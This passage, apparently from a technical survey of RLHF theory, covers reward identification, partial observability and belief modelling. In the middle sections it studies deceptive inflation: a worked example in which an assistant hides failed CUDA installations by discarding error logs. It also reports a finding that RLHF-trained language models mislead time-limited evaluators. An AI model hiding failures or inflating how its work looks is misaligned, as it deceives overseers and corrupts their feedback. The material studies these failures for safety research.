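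Learning an order can also take many questions. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies an evaluator who makes no mistakes and a learner that must recover a reward that is correct everywhere, not just where one policy goes. If rewards can differ at each of H steps, a learner that fixes its questions in advance may need H|S||A|(|S||A| − 1)/2 of them. For RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, that is 66 per step. A learner that chooses its questions one at a time needs only on the order of H|S||A| log(|S||A|), as in sorting a list. With fewer questions than the minimum, the error in the recovered reward can be arbitrarily large.

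A second reply is to accept that the model is wrong and bound the error in terms of how wrong it is. Drago and colleagues note that their bound for the four-answer setting extends to evaluators outside the model class. The divergence between true and predicted answers is then at most that of the best model in the class, plus the same term that shrinks like 1/√n.

This holds for answers about pairs like those in the data, but a policy can still choose badly on other pairs, as the robot with the two groups of evaluators does. When the learner sees only x = (1, 0) and x = (0, −1), the best available model has a divergence of zero and the remaining term vanishes with more data, yet the robot still takes the route with five extra near-collisions. If the linear model were correct, good coverage of both feature directions would have prevented this, because accurate weights for the two features determine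 the prediction for every other comparison. When the model is wrong, the learner needs data on the comparisons that the policy will face. If no pair is more than C times as common among those comparisons as in the data, the root-mean-square error in predicted choices is at most √C times as large as it is on the data, whatever the source of the error. The route with nine more blocks and five more near-collisions never appears in the data, so C is infinite for that choice.

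## When the evaluator sees only part of the state, 2024 to 2026

An evaluator can know exactly what they want, choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and still mislead the learner because they didn't see what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp on video. This violates assumption 2, that the evaluator judges the same states the learner records, and Lang and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2024.

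### How good a trajectory looks

In their model, the learner has the full trajectory τ, while the evaluator receives only an observation O(τ), such as a video or a log file. Several trajectories can produce the same observation. The evaluator therefore holds a belief B(τ′ | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory τ′ that might lie behind the observation o, and judges o by the average return under that belief. The apparent return of a trajectory is

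G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′)

with the sum running over all τ′. The choice probability becomes

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂) )

The belief can be any probability distribution. An evaluator might reach it by Bayes' rule, starting from a guess about how the agent usually behaves, but the results don't require this.

A learner that assumes the classical model treats the log-odds of these choices as differences in true return. As the number of comparisons grows, its estimate converges to G_obs, up to a constant, rather than to G. The policy it trains then maximizes V_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs of π, instead of the value V(π).

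This result holds only if the learner can represent G_obs. With linear rewards, the evaluator's choices depend on the difference in average features under the evaluator's belief, while the classical learner uses the true feature difference x. A weighted sum of the true features may not be able to reproduce those choices, in which case the estimate is only the best available fit, as in any misspecified model.

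The observations also have to be deterministic. If the same trajectory can produce different observations, the learner gets choice frequencies averaged over everything the evaluator might have seen. This averaging distorts the log-odds, as pooling evaluators with two temperatures did.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, a software assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log. Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not errors are discarded, but a failed one with discarded errors leaves the same log as stopping.

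The drivers earn a reward of 1 and a working CUDA installation earns 10. A logged failure costs 5 and a hidden one costs 5 + r, where r ≥ 0 measures how much the evaluator objects to hidden errors. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator suspects with probability h that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it stopped. Silence about CUDA therefore looks worth −h(5 + r), while a logged failure looks worth −5. Hiding errors looks better than logging them if

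h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 0.83, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure half the time isn't suspicious enough to meet it. The table shows the rewards, relative to stopping, that the classical learner infers from this evaluator's choices.

| Outcome of the CUDA step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stops | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, logged | −5 | −2 |
| Failure, hidden | −6 | 0 |
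| Success | 10 | 13 |

The learner has a complete record of the commands, including the one that discards errors, and still rates a hidden failure as harmless. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the true expected reward is 2.5 for trying with normal logging and 2 for trying with hidden errors. Under the learned rewards, these values become 5.5 and 6.5, so the assistant hides its errors. Lang and colleagues trained policies for a range of values of h and r, and the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

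A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so trying with normal logging yields −3.5 on average and the assistant should stop. If h = 0.9, the evaluator values silence at −5.4, which is worse than a logged failure. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, because the log shows that it hid nothing. If h is below the threshold, it attempts the installation and hides any errors. When the chance of success is below one third but not zero, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because an attempt with hidden errors looks the same as stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

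### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how wrong the evaluator is about each trajectory with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))  and  E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

Averaging these over the runs of a policy gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best policy π*:

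- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent value V_obs are both higher than those of π*.
- It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true value V are both lower than those of π*.

The assistant that hides errors from the half-suspicious evaluator shows deceptive inflation. Its failures look 3 points better than they are and happen half the time, so Ē⁺ is 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging. The assistant that tries a hopeless installation shows overjustification. It removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but loses 3.5 in true value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition involves intent, so an assistant can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without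 representing the evaluator's beliefs.

Their main theorem concerns a policy π_obs that maximizes V_obs but not V, and a policy π* that maximizes V but not V_obs. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G on every trajectory. Averaging over runs gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = V_obs(π) − V(π)

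Replacing π* with π_obs raises V_obs and lowers V, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with the higher V_obs, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with the lower V.

The theorem sorts failures into two kinds but doesn't establish how common or serious they are. A learned policy can be optimal even though it looks better than it is, or suboptimal even though it looks worse than it is, and Lang and colleagues construct examples of both. In another of their examples, a run may start in a bad state that the evaluator can't distinguish from a good one. When it does, the policy passes up a later reward because collecting it would reveal where the run began.

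An evaluator who knew the policy and applied Bayes' rule correctly would get the policy's value right on average, since the errors on individual runs would cancel. For example, if the assistant always tries to install CUDA with error messages hidden, silence means the installation failed, so an evaluator who knows this has h = 1 and isn't fooled. But the people whose choices train a policy formed their beliefs before they could know how it would behave.

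In some environments, the evaluator cannot lead the policy to the best outcome, however they answer the comparisons. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three outcomes where the best looks identical to an inferior one, the third looks different, and attempts at the best occasionally end in the third. If the learned reward is higher for the shared appearance, training favours the inferior outcome, because attempts at it always succeed. If the reward is higher for the third outcome, training favours that one.

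### Evaluators who run out of time

Overestimation is easy to measure when an answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer has a return of 1 and a wrong one has a return of 0, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer, the average overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a language model's output. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. This is roughly what the identity behind the theorem would lead us to expect, because if approval rises while accuracy stays the same, either overestimation has risen or underestimation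 has fallen. The evaluators in this study lacked time to check the output, whereas those in the theory of Lang and colleagues cannot see the missing information.

### What a known belief reveals

Now suppose that the learner knows B and uses it to predict choices. Exact choice probabilities then determine how good every observation looks, up to a constant, and the learner has to work back to the return function. Some changes to the return leave no trace. If G′ is such a change, it must satisfy

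Σ B(τ′ | o) G′(τ′) = 0 for every observation o

so that it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever they see. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*, with the further condition that G′ itself comes from adding up rewards over states. They prove that the return functions that fit the choices are exactly the true one plus a member of the ambiguity plus a constant. Unlike potential shaping, a change in the ambiguity can make a different policy optimal.

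The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, the learner can add 100 to the reward for success with discarded errors and subtract 100 from the reward for success with normal logging without changing any choice probability. Under the altered reward, discarding errors is by far the best policy. No number of comparisons can rule out this reward, even though the learner knows the evaluator's belief exactly.

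A second example removes the ambiguity. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install the numerical library NumPy. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. Verbose logging proves that the installation succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes the extra output. A success is worth 5 with default logging and 4 with verbose logging, and a failure is worth −1. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to the assistant having installed NumPy when the log doesn't mention it. If installation succeeds half the time, the classical learner produces an assistant that stops after Python when q is above 0.3, because it gets credit for work it didn't do. When q is below 0.3, the assistant uses verbose logging.

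A learner that knows q can do better, because only one log has two explanations. It can find the reward for installing Python by comparing a NumPy failure after the installation with one before. Returns are sums over states, so adding this reward to the return of doing nothing gives the return of stopping after Python. With q = 0.9, the return for the ambiguous log appears 4.5 higher than that, so the reward for a quiet success is 4.5/0.9 = 5. The same calculation fails for CUDA, where even an empty log has two explanations. The assistant may have done nothing, or it may have tried to install CUDA without the drivers and hidden the failure.

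### Four test cases

Lang and colleagues tested this on both examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the exact choice probability for each of 28 pairs of trajectories, fitted one reward per state by logistic regression, and calculated the best policy for the fitted rewards. The belief-aware learner also received the evaluator's true belief. In each case, all ten training runs led to the same policy. The table shows what the assistant does after the first installation, with r = 1.

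| Second package | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Classical learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 0.1 | h = 0.9 | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 0.5 | q = 0.9 | Stops | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy | 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

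The classical learner fails in all four cases, and modelling the belief leads to the best policy in three of them. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes. In both CUDA cases an ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. They also give an example in which some return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than the classical learner's. Knowing the belief therefore guarantees safety only if the ambiguity vanishes or the learner chooses cautiously among the remaining return functions.

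### Small errors in the assumed belief

Even a learner that models the belief will know it only approximately. For cases without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in B leads to a proportionally small error in the return. If ρ bounds the error in the belief, and the learner picks the return function G̃ whose apparent returns come closest to the evaluator's, then

|G̃ − G| ≤ ρ |G| Q

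where Q is a polynomial of degree five in two numbers that describe the belief. One of these numbers grows without limit as the belief gets closer to leaving an ambiguity, so "small enough" can be very small.

In the NumPy example, an error of 0.1 in the assumed value of q can be harmless or can undo the whole correction. If q is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8, it values a quiet success at 4.5/0.8 ≈ 5.6 instead of 5. That is still more than the 4 for a verbose success, so the assistant correctly uses default logging. If q is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, the unclear log looks only 0.5 better than stopping, and the learner values a quiet success at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. That is less than 4, so the assistant goes back to verbose logging.

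The results so far also assume that the learner knows what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues extend the theory to a learner that knows only how likely each observation is. This learner can still recover the return if the observations are noisy versions of the states, the noise can be inverted mathematically, and the evaluator is a Bayesian who considers every trajectory possible.

### From whole trajectories to features

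The belief B has an entry for every pair of observation and trajectory, which is too many to write down for a realistic task, and people don't think in probabilities over entire state sequences. Lang and Forré suppose that people judge a trajectory by a set of features. In the notation of the classical theory, the true return is θ*·Φ(τ), although Φ(τ) need not be a sum over steps. An evaluator who sees o believes the features are Φ̂(o) and judges o to be worth θ*·Φ̂(o). This also covers an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't understand all of it, such as someone who can't find the error in a mathematical proof.

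If the learner knows Φ and Φ̂, the ambiguity comes from changes θ′ to the weights for which θ′·Φ̂(o) = 0 for every observation. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature vectors that the evaluator sometimes believes in. (Their main results assume that the evaluator states θ*·Φ̂(o) as a number. With comparisons there is also an unknown constant, which is harmless if the features always sum to the same total.)

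One of their examples describes code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator judges four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the feedback contains no information about the weight on vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours them fits the feedback perfectly.

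Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the earlier one. Both vulnerable pieces have the features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes that the first has (0, 0, 0, 1). A classical learner computes a feature difference of zero and predicts even odds between the two. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs computes a difference of one vulnerability, so the log-odds directly give the weight on vulnerabilities. The evaluator can miss some problems but has to catch each kind at least sometimes.

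Prior knowledge can make up for some missing observations. Lang and Forré describe a hand that moves around a small grid to press a button. The evaluator sees the hand from a direction that hides part of its position. The resulting ambiguity remains unless the learner assumes that rewards don't depend on how the scene is rotated or reflected.

The learner also doesn't need the evaluator's exact features. It can use any larger set, as long as one linear map turns both its true features and its believed features into the evaluator's, and no ambiguity remains in the larger set. Lang and Forré propose taking these features from the internal activations of a large AI model. The learner would fit a linear reward to the model's activations on what the evaluator saw, then apply the same reward to the model's activations on the full trajectory.

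For this to work, the model has to process the observations with the same blind spots as the evaluator. This is easiest if the observations only lack some information, because the model doesn't receive it either. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator also misunderstands what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a prompt might change what a model writes without changing its internal representations. They report no experiments.

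### Can anyone measure the belief?

An evaluator's belief can't be inferred from their choices alone. In the NumPy example, the unclear log looks 4.5 better than stopping if the evaluator is 90% sure of success and values it at 5, or if they are 50% sure and value it at 9. The choices depend only on the product, so the learner needs another source of information about the belief. Lang and colleagues specified the belief themselves in their experiments. With real evaluators, researchers could show people logs of runs where the researchers already know what happened, and ask how likely each explanation is.

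*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people's beliefs about how capable an agent is. Its modified regret model assumes that people imagine the agent continuing as well as they believe it can, rather than optimally. Someone who expects a car to drive perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff to a long, safe one. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives less well than expected.

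In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that these beliefs significantly affected preferences and that priming could change the beliefs. In simulations, labels from an evaluator who assumed the agent was optimal often led to worse policies than labels based on a more modest view of it. These beliefs concern what the agent would do next, while Lang and colleagues study beliefs about what it has already done. But how strongly a person suspects a hidden failure depends partly on what they think of the agent. A developer who measured h before training might therefore have to measure it again once evaluators had seen the new policy.

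Instead of modelling evaluators' beliefs, researchers can also train the evaluators or show them more. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests teaching people to choose by return or by regret. The participants learned the dynamics and rewards of a grid world with deterministic transitions, so the experiment doesn't address wrong beliefs about hidden events. In *RLHS* (2025), a model simulates what happens after a user acts on a chatbot's advice, such as whether a product they bought meets their needs, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the result. This removes some guesswork, but the feedback depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

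Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgements of partial observations with a few judgements of complete ones, which are harder to collect. They would also like evaluators to be able to ask the agent what it did, but getting reliable answers from a trained model remains an unsolved problem. All of this theory assumes that the learner sees the complete trajectory. Lang and Forré doubt that this is realistic in very complex environments, and Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that must compute features from its own belief about the state.

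## When the learner must infer the state, 2024 to 2026

A delivery robot's log may contain camera images and proximity alarms but no record of whether a pedestrian was actually in danger. The learner then can't compute the near-collision feature, and assumption 1, that the learner records the true states, fails. Two groups had studied related problems before Zolnouri and Cayci studied this one.

### A hidden state inside the evaluator

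*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models a learner that sees the environment's states but not the evaluator's internal state. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may become frustrated or amused partway through, and that mood affects their opinion of the next sentence, as does the text itself. The reward at a step is therefore r(s,u,a), where s is the environment's state, u is the evaluator's internal state and a is the action. The evaluator compares two runs at p of the H steps, and each preference depends on the difference between the runs' rewards at that step.

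In the general model, u can depend randomly on the whole history. For their guarantees, Kausik and colleagues assume that the history determines u exactly, through an unknown function from a known class. The learner then needs no belief about u, because the reward is an unknown function of the history.

As in Dueling RL, a good policy may need memory. In one example, a run starts in state s₁ and moves at each step to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. It scores 1 if the agent takes action a₂ until s₂ first appears and a₁ from then on, and 0 otherwise. A policy that remembers the run can always score 1. An agent without memory that is in s₁ at the third step can't tell whether s₂ has already appeared, so it averages at most 3/4.

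To avoid treating every history as a separate state, the algorithm of Kausik and colleagues, POR-UCRL, relies on the fact that the visible states still follow ordinary Markov dynamics. It learns the transitions from single steps and only the rewards from histories. Kausik and colleagues designed it for evaluators who score one run at a time. They prove that the shortcut Pacchiano and colleagues had warned against, treating each pair of runs as a single option, fails whenever policies differ in value. For comparisons they extend the selection rule of Dueling RL instead. Up to logarithms, the regret over T rounds is then at most of order

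( p|S|√(H|A|) + Σ √(D_h log 𝒩_h) ) √T

The sum runs over the p steps with feedback, D_h is the eluder dimension of the possible reward functions at step h, and 𝒩_h is the number of functions needed to approximate them.

Feedback during a run can greatly reduce regret. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If the learner gets feedback only when the whole combination is right, its regret must be at least of order √(10⁶T). If each correct digit produces a faint click, the learner can work out the dials one at a time, and the measure of difficulty in the regret bound falls from about a million to 10. Kausik and colleagues prove this for scores, not comparisons, using an algorithm that estimates action values directly instead of learning rewards and dynamics separately.

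### Optimal policies without states or rewards

If the environment's state is hidden as well, it isn't obvious that a best policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) defines a Direct Preference Process, which has neither states nor rewards. The agent receives observations and takes actions, and the next observation may depend on the entire history. The goal is expressed as a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a higher-ranked distribution.

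A complete and transitive ranking doesn't guarantee that a single policy is best both at the start of a run and later in it. In one counterexample, pressing a button is good if the run is certain to begin in a particular way, and bad otherwise. At the start, that beginning is only a possibility, so the best plan never presses the button. Once the run has begun that way, the best plan presses it.

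The missing property is consistency, which means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B as one possible outcome of a lottery does not make the lottery worse. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that every complete, transitive and consistent ranking has a deterministic optimal policy, which can be constructed by working backwards from the last step.

Such a ranking need not come from a reward. Suppose the designer wants the delivery robot to have as few near-collisions as possible on average, and to use progress only to break ties. An optimal policy exists, but no reward reproduces the ranking, because under any finite penalty for near-collisions, some gain in progress would make up for a small enough increase in risk. The mismatch matters less in practice because a reward that produces the wrong ranking can still lead to the optimal policy. In a finite problem, a large enough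 penalty for near-collisions will do so.

Agents can't store every history, so Colaço Carr and colleagues also ask when a summary is enough. They prove that it is enough under two conditions. First, the ranking must depend only on how often each combination of summary and action occurs. Second, histories of the same length with the same summary must have the same probabilities for the next observation, and must still share a summary after that observation arrives.

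A belief about the hidden state meets the second condition if it comes from the correct model, because Bayes' rule computes the next belief from the current one, the action and the new observation. If the reward is an average over the belief, the first condition holds too, and remembering more than the belief doesn't help. Zolnouri and Cayci use beliefs this way, but compute them from a model that is only approximately correct.

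### From sensor readings to belief features

Their method turns recorded observations into a reward in four steps:

1. Fit a hidden-state model to recorded runs. It gives the probability of each next state after a state and action, and of each observation in a state.
2. Go through every compared run and update a belief about the current state after each action and observation.
3. Average the features φ(s,a) over the belief at each step, sum them over the run, and subtract one run's total from the other's.
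4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to these feature differences by maximum likelihood, with the length of θ limited to B.

The second step is called filtering. If b is the current belief, a the action and o the new observation, the next belief b′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s,a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the possible current states s. The sum predicts the next state, and the factor in front favours the states that explain the observation well. The third step uses the belief features

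φ(b,a) = Σ b(s) φ(s,a)

A reward based only on the latest observation can't replace them, because the same alarm is stronger evidence of danger in a crowded street than in an empty one.

Suppose the delivery robot has a near-collision on 20% of its passes around a certain corner. Its proximity alarm sounds in 80% of near-collisions and 20% of safe passes. When the alarm sounds, a near-collision and a safe pass are equally likely, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2, so the correct belief in a near-collision is 0.5. A learned model that puts the false alarm rate at 9% instead of 20% gives a belief of about 0.7.

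Suppose the first run covers three blocks and sets off this alarm, while the second covers two blocks safely. The correct feature difference is x = (1, 0.5), but the learner computes x̃ = (1, 0.7). With the true weights θ* = (1, −2), the correct gap is 1 − 1 = 0, so an evaluator who judges by the correct belief picks each run half the time. The learner can fit these even odds with x̃ only if θ₁ + 0.7θ₂ = 0. If it has already estimated θ₁ = 1 from other pairs, its estimate of θ₂ is about −1.43, which understates the harm of a near-collision by more than a quarter. Further answers about such pairs make the learner more certain of this wrong estimate.

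Uncertainty about the state makes a reward weight harder to estimate even when the beliefs are correct. If the belief in a near-collision always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, the second entry of x for two single-corner runs is at most 0.2, whereas it could be 1 if the states were known. That feature's entry in the comparison covariance is then at most 1/25 of what it could be with known states, so the learner may need 25 times as many comparisons to estimate the weight equally well.

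### When belief errors die out

Errors in the model affect the belief at every step and could add up over a long run. Bayes' rule can also magnify them. For example, if two beliefs put the probability of danger at 1% and 0.1%, a reading that is 99 times as likely in danger as in safety raises them to 50% and 9%. Such readings are rare if danger is rare, so Zolnouri and Cayci bound the average error over possible readings, not the error after each one.

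Their condition uses two measures of overlap, known as Dobrushin coefficients. The overlap of two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no outcome is possible under both. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action. A high κ_P means that the hidden state quickly forgets its past. κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations in any two states, so it is low if the sensor separates some pair of states well. The condition is

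α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Let e_t be the average belief error at step t, measured in total variation, which for a yes-or-no state is the difference between the two probabilities. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that

e_{t+1} ≤ α e_t + c

where c is the fresh error from each step and is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If c = 0.01, the successive bounds are 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on, and they never exceed 0.02. In general, the average error stays below c/(1 − α), however long the run.

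The condition is most demanding when the sensor is most informative. With a useless sensor, κ_Φ is 1 and α is 1 − κ_P. As the sensor comes close to revealing the state, α approaches 4(1 − κ_P). Part of this increase comes from the magnifying effect of Bayes' rule, which contributes a factor of 2 − κ_Φ. Curtis McDonald and Serdar Yüksel obtained that factor in 2020 for filters that start from a wrong belief.

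The remaining 2(1 − κ_Φ) comes from how the new proof works. The readings follow the true model, but the proof twice replaces their distribution with the one predicted by the learner's belief. Each replacement adds the distance between the two distributions. A good sensor increases this distance because it makes different beliefs predict more different readings.

Good sensors also correct beliefs, and the condition doesn't account for this. Suppose a street is either crowded or quiet, stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and has a camera that reports its state correctly 99% of the time. Then κ_P = 0.2, κ_Φ = 0.02 and α is about 3.2, so the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose also that the learned model puts the probability of no change at 0.8. If both models start out certain that the street is crowded, their predictions for the next step differ by 0.1, but a single camera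 reading cuts the average difference to about 0.006. With the camera switched off, α is 0.8 and the condition holds. Zolnouri and Cayci describe their condition as sufficient and don't claim that it is necessary.

Slow state changes break the condition, but a large number of states doesn't by itself. If a user's goal stays the same throughout a conversation, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1 with any sensor. Zolnouri and Cayci give a four-state example that meets the condition, with κ_P = 0.71, κ_Φ = 0.32 and α = 0.88. At that κ_P, the earlier history can change the prediction of the next state by at most 0.29 for a given action. The guarantee therefore weakens as remembering the past becomes more useful.

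### How belief errors reach the reward

Suppose the average belief error per step is at most ε in every compared run, and no φ(s,a) is longer than L. Then each feature difference is wrong by at most 4HLε. In the earlier bound without belief error, the gap between each label and its predicted probability averaged zero at θ*, so the noise cancelled as n grew. In the alarm example, though, the labels average 0.5, while the true weights with the wrong feature difference predict σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. This average gap of 0.1 is the same in every comparison, so it doesn't cancel as n grows.

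Zolnouri and Cayci split the gradient of the loss at θ* into the part that correct features would give, which shrinks with n, and a remainder caused by the wrong features. Let Σ̃ be the comparison covariance computed from the learned beliefs. With high probability, Theorem 6.9 bounds |θ̂ − θ*| in the norm of Σ̃ + ζI by the sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error:** (C/γ) √( (d log(1 + 4H²L²/(ζd)) + log(1/δ)) / n )
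- **Belief error:** (8HLε / (γ√ζ)) (1 + HLB/2)
- **Regularisation:** 2B√ζ

Here γ is the same curvature constant as before, which depends exponentially on HLB, and ζ = 16c_ζH²L²ε(1 + ε) for some c_ζ above 1. The factor C depends on c_ζ and grows as c_ζ approaches 1. The proof needs this much regularisation because wrong beliefs can make a direction look less well covered than it is, and the inverse of Σ̃ would then overweight the label noise in that direction. The belief term has √ζ in the denominator because the proof covers the case where all the feature errors point in a direction with no coverage.

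Only the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With HL = 1, B = 1, c_ζ = 2 and ε = 0.001, ζ is about 0.032 and γ about 0.105. The belief term is then 0.64 and the regularisation term 0.36, so the bound can't fall below about 1.0, however many comparisons are used. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 are never more than about 4 apart in this norm, so a belief error of only 0.001 keeps the bound at or above about a quarter of that maximum distance. The table shows how this floor changes with ε.

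| Belief error ε | Belief term | Regularisation term | Floor | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

At an error of 0.02, the bound is useless because every permitted estimate satisfies it. The floor grows like √ε in the worst case for coverage. If the comparisons cover every direction well, a similar argument gives an error proportional to ε.

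Proving that ε is small is harder still. The theorem requires accurate beliefs in all 2n runs at once, and the formula for ε contains the term

( log(2n/δ) / (H(1 − α)) ) (4/3 + 2α/(1 − α))

which doesn't depend on how good the model is. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, it is about 71/H. Certifying a belief error of 0.001 by this formula would take runs of about 71,000 steps, even with a perfect model, whose beliefs contain no error at all. The term also grows slowly with n, so additional comparisons raise the certified floor slightly. This looks repairable. The proof of the reward bound uses only the average feature error over the dataset, and an average over many independent runs is much easier to control than the worst of them.

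The paper also bounds the value of the policy that collected the data, by multiplying the reward bound by L/√ζ and dividing by one minus the discount factor. This corollary adds nothing, because the regularisation term alone then contributes 2BL divided by one minus the discount factor, which is already the most that the values under two permitted rewards can differ.

### Fitting the hidden-state model

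The reward theorem applies to beliefs from any source with a known error, including a neural network that maps histories directly to beliefs. For the main case, Zolnouri and Cayci also analyse how to learn the hidden-state model. They assume its probabilities are log-linear, meaning proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features.

The learner uses a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for incomplete data. It first uses the current model to estimate the probability of each hidden state at every time step, given the whole recorded run. It then moves the parameters in the direction that makes the completed runs more probable, and repeats. A covariance matrix estimated from a separate pilot sample scales the updates, so that poorly measured directions don't slow the method down. If the starting point is close enough to the truth and the observations can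 identify the parameters, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor determined by the amount of data. Substituting this error into the belief and reward bounds gives a guarantee for the whole procedure, from unlabelled runs to reward weights.

A further extension replaces the log-linear model with wide two-layer neural networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. This adds an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the network's width.

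### Three synthetic experiments

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each part of the chain separately on simulated data. To test filtering, they used models with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 possible observations, and ran the true filter and a slightly wrong one on the same 25-step histories. The average belief error rose at first and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. It was larger for models with a higher α and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the parameters.

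The experiment on fitting the hidden-state model used 25 states, 15 actions and runs of 200 steps. Each trial had 25,000 pilot runs and 80,000 runs for the fit. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a reference version that approximated unlimited data. The 50 trials came from only five models, and the median error fell for each. Zolnouri and Cayci had kept these models because they passed checks of the theorem's conditions, so the experiment shows that the conditions can hold but doesn't measure how often they do.

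In the reward experiment, the researchers generated correct belief features with d = 5 and H = 10 and disturbed them by a chosen amount instead of running a filter. They drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model with the correct features and fitted the reward with the disturbed ones. They used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons and belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30. Over 100 trials per setting, the median error in the reward fell as the number of comparisons grew and was generally larger for larger belief errors.

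The measured errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but this was guaranteed because the bound is larger than any possible error. At the smallest belief error, 0.05, the belief and regularisation terms add up to about 8, while no permitted estimate can be more than about 4.4 from the truth in that norm. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effects but does not test the size of the bound. None of the experiments used human choices or trained a policy on the learned reward.

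### Whose belief the labels follow

The theorem assumes that the evaluator prefers the first run with probability σ(θ*·x), where x is computed from the correct belief. The evaluator must therefore know no more than the learner's log contains, and must interpret it with the true model, which the learner doesn't have. Someone who watches the same blurred footage and knows the street well might come close to meeting both conditions.

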